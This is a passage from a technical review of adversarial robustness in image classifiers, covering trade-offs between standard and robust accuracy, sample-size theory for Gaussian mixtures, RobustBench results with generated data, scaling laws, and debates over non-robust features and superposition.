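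Even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard training fails to reach the lowest robust error exactly when ε > 0 and r ≥ 2. Adversarial training loses standard accuracy under the same condition. If r = 1, μ is an eigenvector of Σ, so there is no trade-off. The earlier two-coordinate example, with variances of 1 and 0.0025, has r = 2, and its budget of 0.1 gives a τ of about 0.036. In the limit, standard training would give the Bayes classifier on every rotated copy of that mixture, and adversarial training would give the optimal robust classifier.

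Kumano's simulations use 100 dimensions, a mean of length 1.96 and an attack budget of 0.8. The table gives results for ten-layer models trained on 1,000 tasks. The last row follows from the formulas for the two optimal classifiers.

| Demonstrations | Standard training, standard accuracy | Standard training, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
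|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Unlimited, optimal weights | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 77.9% |

The adversarially trained model is close to its limit. The model with standard training is still far above its limit of 5.4%, and its robust accuracy varied widely between runs. On average it was less robust with 100 demonstrations than with 10, because better estimates of the covariance let it rely more on the low-noise directions that an attacker can reverse.

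With many orthogonal clusters, the most accurate classifier is also nearly the most robust, so standard training with the pReLU network could find a robust classifier. When r ≥ 2, the most accurate classifier is not the most robust, so even a model that learns it perfectly is less robust than it could be, and a better architecture can't solve this problem under standard training.

Robust prediction can also require more demonstrations than standard prediction. Kumano considers means of length about √d and a perturbation budget that cancels all but a constant length of the mean. In this setting, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed margin of the lowest standard error, but coming within the same margin of the lowest robust error takes on the order of √d demonstrations.

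These theorems mostly assume that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Kumano's proof that gradient flow finds these weights covers only two layers and r ≤ 2, with most of the weights fixed. The new tasks also differ from the old ones only by a rotation. A test on photographs loosened these restrictions by using six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention and categories absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The attacker in these tests altered each image's leading principal components rather than its pixels.

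## Whether more data makes image classifiers robust

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require about ε²√d training samples where standard accuracy requires one. They were prompted by a failure on the photographs in CIFAR-10, on which they had adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common kind of deep image classifier. Under attack, it classified nearly every training image correctly but only 47% of test images, which was still the best published result in 2018. Its standard accuracy on test images was about 87%. (The paper prints this figure as an error rate, which must be a slip.) On MNIST, the same method gave a robust accuracy of around 90% on test images, close to the figure for training images.

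They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. To test the role of sample size, they trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. For each subset size and attack budget, they recorded the best accuracy across all the networks and training budgets they tried. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy.

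Part of this difference may only reflect the lower accuracy achievable under attack, which is a problem with any fixed accuracy target. The SVHN curves are better evidence because the dataset is large enough for standard accuracy to level off, and robust accuracy kept rising well after that point.

Schmidt and colleagues also tried the rounding idea from their binary-feature model in neural networks. They replaced a network's first layer with a fixed one that passes on only the part of each pixel value above a low threshold and the part above a high one. Consistent with the theory, this greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. On MNIST, even with ordinary training, the modified network came close to the best robust accuracy of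 the time against a budget of 0.1.

### Training for too long

Some of the 2018 gap probably came from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described robust overfitting, in which a network's robust error on test images reaches a minimum partway through adversarial training and then rises, while its robust error on the training images keeps falling. A network that has fitted its whole training set under attack, like the one from 2018, has likely trained past that minimum, and stopping earlier would improve it without more images.

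The linear classifiers from the earlier sections can lose robustness in a similar way. This happens on the spherical mixture with α = 2, ‖μ‖₂ = σ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in both training and testing. Gradient descent on the hinge loss, started from zero weights, gives the averaging classifier after one step, with a robust accuracy of 62.4%. Training to convergence on the same examples lowers the robust accuracy to 57.6%, because the examples no longer have equal influence on the weights.

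Researchers now routinely guard against the problem by testing the network on attacked validation images during training and keeping the best version. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does this after every pass through the data, although it studies a different failure, a sudden collapse of robustness in forms of adversarial training that use less compute. The 2018 subsampling curves are harder to interpret without such a safeguard, since a small dataset is also easier to overfit.

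### Real and generated images

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a more effective attack. One CIFAR-10 entry's score fell from 75.3% to 73.1% this way. The CIFAR figures below are for ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255.

Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network, which used unlabelled images from outside CIFAR-10, has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on the leaderboard. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) found that additional real images raised the robust accuracy of a larger network by almost 9 points. Gowal and colleagues (2021) then used images from a generative model in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and Wang and colleagues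 (2023) used a better generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

The table covers one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 267 million parameters. CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes instead of 10. Its figures also come from RobustBench.

| Images added in training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
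|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| Real images | 91.1% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 36.9% |
| 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% | – | – |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because they come from the same study. The later results also benefit from changes in the training method.

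The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number. For the smaller WideResNet-28-10, going from 1 million to 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7% to 63.4%. Using 20 million images from the better generator gave 67.3%.

Added images, real or generated, are now almost essential for a top place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The top 37 entries all use them, and the best entry without them has a robust accuracy of 58.1%. But training methods have also improved a lot. WideResNet-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 44.0% in a 2018 entry, and a later entry reached 58.0% with the same architecture and no added images. Plain adversarial training accounts for little of that rise, since a recent baseline for the same architecture, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), is 48.2%.

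### Why generated images help

RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, because the generators behind these entries were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learner that starts from n samples, including one that first trains a generator on those samples and then trains a classifier on the output, so generated images can't get around the bound. If robust accuracy rises from 57% to 71% with the same 50,000 real images, a shortage of real images can't have kept it at 57%.

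Generated data can still help a learner that makes poor use of its samples. In the Gaussian mixture with α = 2, ‖μ‖₂ = σ = 1, normally distributed entries of μ and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6/√d, adversarial training directly on the 2d real examples gives a robust accuracy of 59.9%. The learner can instead use the real examples only to estimate the mean by averaging, and then generate unlimited new examples from a spherical mixture with the estimated mean. Because the new examples are unlimited, adversarial training on them soft-thresholds the estimated mean at 0.6/√d. This raises robust accuracy to 65.9%, close to the 66.3% that the best possible learner achieves from the same 2d real examples.

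The 6-point gain comes from fitting a smooth distribution instead of particular noisy examples, with no new data about μ. However, the generator has the advantage of assuming the right kind of distribution. An image generator's architecture may provide a similar advantage for photographs.

### Network size and computing power

Larger networks are more robust, and the gain from size is greater with more training images. Without added images, one training method on the leaderboard gains 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 by moving from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16. With 1 million generated images, moving from the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 adds 3.5 points, and with additional real images it adds 3.1. A leaderboard record that uses both more data and a larger network therefore can't be credited to either alone.

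Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the two by varying them independently. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They also used seven versions of the generators, whose output ranged from poor to very realistic. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once, which leaves little room for robust overfitting. They then fitted a formula of the form

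loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are, so poor images both slow the improvement and lower the final limit.

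For realistic images, the best way to use more computation was to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. For the least realistic images, most of the extra computation had to go into a larger network. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%.

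That was still the highest CIFAR-10 figure on RobustBench in spring 2026. In July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024.

### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. This is a very long extrapolation, and the exact ceiling is uncertain. For one of the generators, three ways of fitting the results predicted losses between 0.50 and 0.63 at 10²⁵ operations.

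To find out what might cause a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team classified about 64% of the attacked versions correctly on average, and did about 25 percentage points better on the originals. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, almost the same as the fitted ceiling.

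Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to identify 727 invalid images, which no longer showed what their label said after the attack. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The definition of robust error still counts the original label as correct, as it does for Gaussian clouds, even if an attacked image of a horse now really looks like something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the people's 96.5%.

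The close match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks targeted the network rather than the viewers and three colleagues are a small sample. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the human figure would probably change as networks improve. The study still makes a good case that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change the content of some CIFAR-10 images, and that more data can't remove the resulting errors.

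### ImageNet and web-scale data

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was 59.7% in RobustBench's tables in spring 2026, against ℓ∞ attacks with the smaller budget of 4/255. Most of the progress on ImageNet has come without larger training sets. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust models as using no additional data. A ResNet-50 from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 35.0%, and a 2023 network of similar size has 49.5%. The 2023 network comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, where Singh, Croce and Hein found that small changes to the architecture and training method had a large effect on robustness.

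More data may still help a lot at a much larger scale. Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a very large network on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion images from the web. The network reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. Both the network and the dataset were larger than before, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data.

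In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often various alterations made a model misclassify an image it had originally classified correctly. Models with ten times as much training data had a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, but they also tended to be larger, so the difference can't be attributed to data alone. When the fit included both factors, ten times as much data lowered the failure rate by only 0.5 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5.

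These numbers aren't comparable with RobustBench's. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and the images were altered in ways such as colour shifts, overlaid patterns and artistic styles, with no limit on the size of the change and no search for the worst case. The models also differed in architecture and in how carefully their training images were selected. The most robust one was trained on 142 million selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many. The study shows how such differences can confound the effect of data more than it measures that effect on worst-case robustness.

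### How well the Gaussian theory fits

The image results agree with the theory in direction, since robust accuracy is still rising at dataset sizes where standard accuracy has nearly levelled off. But the theory does not account for the size of the effect. As calculated earlier, the √d theorem implies little or no gap for a problem that has CIFAR-10's dimensions and already needs thousands of images for standard accuracy.

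The speed of improvement also differs from the theory. Under Dan and colleagues' rates, excess robust risk is proportional to d/n, so a hundred times as much data removes 99% of it. For WideResNet-28-10, a hundred times as many generated images reduced robust error from 39.3% to 36.6%. Even if 10 points of this error are unavoidable, the excess fell by only about 9%. The comparison is rough, because network size and generator quality also limit how much more images can help. The Gaussian theorems include neither factor, so they couldn't have predicted the measured curve.

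A slow rise would also fit several other explanations. If robust classifiers have to be more complex than accurate ones, as Nakkiran proposed, learning them should take more data and larger networks, and on the leaderboard larger networks do gain more from added images. In the distributions that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, robust learning is slow because it depends on rare points near the edges of the classes. Neither explanation requires Gaussian noise in the weights, so the rising curves are only weak evidence that this noise is the cause.

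The results with generated images are harder to explain by a simple shortage of samples. WideResNet-70-16 reached a robust accuracy of 66.1% with 100 million generated images and 65.9% with additional real images, although only the real images contained new information about what the classes look like. Much of the benefit of the real images may therefore have come from giving adversarial training more examples to fit. A better training method could perhaps achieve the same benefit with the original 50,000 images.

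## Whether image classifiers must give up accuracy to be robust

More training data and better methods have raised robust accuracy on image benchmarks, but adversarially trained networks still make more errors on clean images than ordinary networks do. If images contain faint features that predict the label better than the robust features do, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues would imply that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. But the loss could also come from imperfect training, in which case better methods could remove it.

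### The cost in current networks

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, compared ordinary and robust networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs of nine kinds of animal. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, made the same comparison on medical images, including tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST). The table adds the CIFAR-10 figures of Raghunathan and colleagues from an earlier section.

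| Images | Study | Budget in training | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Raghunathan and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Springer and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Springer and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.8% | 82.9% |
| PathMNIST | Mouton and colleagues | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 88.6% | 76.1% |
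| OctMNIST | Mouton and colleagues | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 82.9% | 72.6% |

Robust training on CIFAR-10 now sacrifices less accuracy than it once did. The WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images has a standard accuracy of 93.3%, about 2 points below a typical ordinary network. This gap probably understates the loss, because an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same generated images, would likely do better than a typical one. The loss can still be large on harder images. In Kumano's 2026 experiments on Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 10 points.

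How much accuracy a robust network loses on unattacked images also depends on which images are tested. When Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar defects, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OctMNIST. It helped on four of their five datasets. A hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images might therefore prefer the robust network even if it expects no attacks.

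### Training on images that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence that real networks use fragile but informative features comes from Ilyas and colleagues. For each image in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose a new class, changed the image very slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and gave the image the new label. A picture of a dog might then be labeled "cat" but still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

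They did this in two ways. In one, they chose the new class at random, so an image's visible content did not predict its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all images of a given class the same wrong label. Visible content then predicted the label perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would misclassify every clean test image.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
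|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The new networks' training data contained hardly any useful signal except the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in clean images and help predict their class.

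The model of Tsipras and colleagues behaves the same way. The earlier example had p = 0.95 and 10,000 faint features of mean 0.03y. If every faint feature is shifted by −0.06y and all the labels are reversed, the faint features match the new labels as well as they matched the old ones, while the strong feature x₁ has the wrong sign 95% of the time. The best classifier for this altered data gives x₁ a negative weight, but the faint features outweigh it, and the classifier is still 99.4% accurate on clean data, compared with 99.95% for the Bayes classifier. Real networks lose far more accuracy, so the visible features in images must have more influence on training than x₁ has here.

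Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building training images that should contain only the features a robust network uses. For each original training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good standard accuracy and substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, training produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from fragile features in the data.

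One objection is that the attacks might add traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%, in the version with random labels. The objection applies much less to the fixed-rule version, because the visible features of the original image favour the wrong answer there.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label version on five kinds of medical image. The networks trained on attacked images reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not use a fixed rule to assign labels, so leakage could account for some of this accuracy. Their results still make it unlikely that informative fragile features occur only in a few photograph collections.

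Springer and colleagues suggest that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. They took networks trained only on attacked, relabelled images and tested them on a set designed to contain only robust features. On the more robust versions of this test set, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 21% and 23% when the new labels were random, and at most 14%, a little above chance, when they followed a fixed rule. Fragile and robust features therefore seem to overlap, but the measured overlap is small.

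### Attacks that contain no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied with attacks from which a new network learns nothing useful. A standard attack on a picture of a dog, aimed at the class "plane", may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task. Each step of the attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing the other ten towards the right one. The resulting changes to the picture were mostly specific to the target network.

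Both kinds of attack succeeded against the target network more than 98% of the time. Nakkiran then trained new networks on the attacked images, labelling each image with the class after its true class.

| Attack | Also fools a new ordinary network | Accuracy of network trained on the attacks, true labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
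| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the new attacks, the networks learned the visible content and the shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They pointed out that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, which supports their explanation of why other attacks transfer. A later philosophical survey, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), concluded that even initially sceptical researchers had replicated and largely extended the original findings.

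Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fragility comes entirely from training. Every image is almost all black or almost all white, with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. As with the Gaussian clusters, training produces a fragile network although a robust one exists.

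Both sides agree that some adversarial examples exploit quirks specific to one network and others exploit fragile features. Only the second kind matters for the trade-off, because removing a fragile feature lowers accuracy if it carries information that no robust feature provides, while removing a network's quirks does not. The relabelling experiments show that fragile features are enough for moderate accuracy, but not that the last few points of accuracy depend on them. In the Tsipras model, this would amount to showing that the faint features are informative without showing that p is below 1. The drop of 2 to 12 points that Mouton and colleagues measured after adversarial training is closer to the evidence needed, though part of it may come from the difficulty of adversarial training itself.

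### The distance between classes

The main argument that the trade-off is avoidable starts from the distances between images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes and found it to be about 0.74 on MNIST, 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on SVHN. Perturbations are typically limited to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on the other two, so the classes in each dataset are more than twice that limit apart.

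If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacker can move an image by at most ε, which leaves it more than ε from every image of another class, so the nearest image still has the right label. Two Gaussians never satisfy this condition, because each has some density everywhere. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods.

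Bhagoji and colleagues reached a compatible result with their optimal-transport bound. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each budget, they computed the lowest robust error any classifier can have on that sample. The classes were so well separated under ℓ∞ attacks that Bhagoji and colleagues moved those bounds to an appendix and focused on ℓ2 attacks.

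They then compared the bounds with adversarially trained networks that had standard accuracies of 99.9% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. The networks' robust error was higher than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training failed at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Because the bound and the attack used the same images, some classifier could have achieved a lower robust error on them than the networks did. A stronger attack could find more errors in the networks, which would widen the gap.

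Neither result shows that a robust classifier exists for new images. A finite sample in many dimensions is nearly always well separated, even if no classifier can tell the underlying classes apart. In the first section's example with a mean of 0.2 in each of 100 coordinates, σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, no classifier has a robust accuracy above 50%. But in a sample of 1,000 points from each class, the closest pair from opposite classes is typically about 2.2 apart, more than five times the 0.4 that an attacker could bridge. This dataset would pass the separation test, and the optimal-transport bound for the sample would be zero.

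The distances between images are thus compatible with a severe trade-off, though they rule out one simple explanation for it, that the training sets contain many nearly identical images with different labels. The distances don't show whether images resemble this Gaussian example, because that depends on what lies between the sampled images. Human vision, which Nakkiran appealed to, is better evidence that a robust classifier exists.

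Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. The nearest-image rule classifies its training images perfectly and robustly, but it does poorly on new CIFAR-10 photographs because images that are close in pixel distance often show different things.

### How far a robust boundary must move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how much robustness costs when the learner may use any classifier at all. With two classes and unlimited data, they compare the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier with that of the optimal robust classifier. Within any bounded region, the largest distance between the two is

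- at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth;
- at most of order √ε if it may have corners.

The result holds for every norm. It assumes that both class densities vary gradually near the Bayes boundary, and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other farther from the boundary.

This tightly limits the loss of accuracy. Both labels are equally likely at the Bayes boundary, so a small shift in the boundary affects only inputs for which they are almost equally likely. If the boundary moves by h, the affected strip has width h and the more likely label's advantage within it is also of order h, so standard error rises by order h². For a smooth boundary, this increase is of order ε², the same rate that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved for Gaussian mixtures under small ℓ∞ attacks.

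The earlier example with a minority class of 20% and means of length 1 illustrates the rate. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the optimal robust threshold is 0.077 away from the Bayes threshold, which lowers standard accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points. At a budget of 0.05, the threshold is 0.036 away and standard accuracy is about 0.01 points lower.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with work on simple classes of classifier, in which they include the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, but that theorem covers classifiers of any complexity. The two results are compatible because the constants in the new bounds depend on the distribution and grow with its dimension d, in proportion to d in the smooth case. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and the usual perturbation limit is ε = 8/255, or roughly 0.031. This makes dε about 95, whereas pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative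 at this limit unless the remaining constant is very small. The bound shows that the loss of accuracy vanishes as ε shrinks, but not that the loss is small at 8/255.

Even if an accurate, robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data than is available. Their finite-data theorem guarantees the same rates only once the number of samples exceeds about ε^(−Cd), where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, this number has more than 6,900 digits. Fewer samples may well be enough, particularly if images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, but the theorem doesn't show that 50,000 images suffice.

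### Attacks that change the right answer

Some of the measured loss of accuracy may come from the usual definition of robust error, which counts any answer other than the original label as wrong, even when the attack has changed the correct label. In an analysis that first appeared in 2025, Vilucchio and colleagues separate attacks that change the correct label from those that don't, for linear classifiers. In their basic model, the inputs come from a single Gaussian and the true label is the sign of w⋆·x. They call an attack consistent if it leaves w⋆·x unchanged, so a consistent attack can only move the input parallel to the true boundary.

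Such an attack can use only the part of the learned weights ŵ that is perpendicular to w⋆. Under ℓ2 attacks, a consistent attack that changes the classifier's answer exists exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|,

where ŵ⊥ is that perpendicular part. An unrestricted attacker has the full length ‖ŵ‖₂ to work with. For labels without noise, the robust error under consistent attacks therefore equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller budget, ε multiplied by ‖ŵ⊥‖₂/‖ŵ‖₂. This ratio is the sine of the angle between the learned and the true weights.

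The next table applies the formula to inputs with independent standard normal coordinates and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Cosine of the angle between ŵ and w⋆ | Standard error | Robust error, any attack | Robust error, consistent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 40.6% | 24.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

In the last row the classifier is the true rule, so any attack that changes its answer also changes the true label. Under the usual definition, these changes still count as errors, and the robust error is 38.3%. As a classifier improves, such errors make up a growing share of the total. Accordingly, Vilucchio and colleagues find that error under consistent attacks falls faster with more training data than ordinary robust error does. Their condition is stricter than keeping the true label the same, because an input can move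 towards the true boundary without crossing it. A classifier's error under label-preserving attacks is therefore at least its consistent error and at most its ordinary robust error.

Nakkiran's attacks on image networks resemble consistent attacks. They exploit what is specific to one trained model and avoid directions that other networks also respond to, much as a consistent attack avoids the direction of w⋆.

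If labels are noisy, as in a Gaussian mixture, a consistent attack must leave the probability of each label unchanged. The Bayes classifier depends only on these probabilities, so no consistent attack can change its prediction. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust, for any distribution, and none of the trade-offs in the earlier sections remain.

This doesn't solve the problem for images. If a faint texture predicts "cat", erasing it changes the probability of "cat" given the pixels, so the attack is inconsistent by definition. But a person still sees the same cat and expects the same answer, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon. Where a change is large enough to alter what people see as well, as in the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues identified, the failure is due to a budget that is too large.

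### Other explanations of vulnerability

In high dimensions, concentration of measure can place almost all points close to a region of small probability. Suppose a class is a spherical Gaussian with σ = 1 and a classifier mislabels 1% of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half the class lies within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of a mislabelled point, and at least 95% lies within a distance of 4. These distances are small compared with the distance from a typical point to the centre, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions. Any classifier that still made a few errors would then be vulnerable to small perturbations.

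Bhagoji and colleagues point out that such bounds don't apply to a classifier with no standard error and take effect only above a critical budget. Concentration can't explain how fragile ordinary networks are, because adversarially trained networks make more standard errors yet are far harder to attack. Images are also much less spread out than a spherical Gaussian. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier can exist if each class is concentrated in a very small volume and these volumes are far enough apart.

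A robust classifier may exist, and the data may be sufficient to identify it, but finding it could take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that for some tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier if it can use the data only through estimated averages. Nakkiran used a hard function to construct a task where the obstacle is the time needed to run a robust classifier. Both results concern specially designed tasks. The gains that image classifiers make from larger networks and more computation are consistent with computational hardness, but also with several other explanations.

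A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them share directions, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to the resulting interference. Suppose a network stores 100 features as random directions in 20 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.18. If an attacker changes 99 of the features by only 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, the network's estimate of the remaining feature moves by about 0.9, although the feature itself has not changed. Small changes add up in the same way when a linear classifier is under an ℓ∞ attack.

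Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a reason. A small network had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 internal dimensions, and 30 of the features were 30 times as strong as the other 70. In all four settings, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features, while standard training kept all 70 in two of the settings. The result links superposition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the task was reconstruction rather than classification, and Elimadi chose which features would be faint.

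These explanations have different implications for accuracy. If interference is the main cause, a wider network could store the same features with less overlap and might keep its accuracy. If networks become robust by dropping informative features, they lose some accuracy at any width. Concentration implies a limit for every classifier, while hardness implies a limit for every practical training method. These causes can act together, and no experiment described here measures how much each contributes to the accuracy loss on images.

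### Where real features resemble a Gaussian mixture

The internal features of a trained network may resemble a Gaussian mixture, even though the pixels of photographs do not. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) build a classifier on this idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They fit one Gaussian to the features that a large pretrained network produces for each class, then assign each image to the class whose Gaussian best fits its features. The fitted means and covariances give a formula for how far the features can move before the predicted class changes. Dividing that distance by the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change gives a distance the image itself can move without changing the prediction.

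Emmanouilidis and colleagues took a pretrained network that had already undergone adversarial training and trained extra layers on top of it to give each class a Gaussian distribution. Their training loss rewarded equal variance in all directions within a class, and for ImageNet it also penalised departures from a Gaussian shape. All classes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet then passed as Gaussian in a statistical test of skewness and tail weight. This shows that a network can be trained to turn photographs into something close to a Gaussian mixture, but not that ordinary networks do so without such training.

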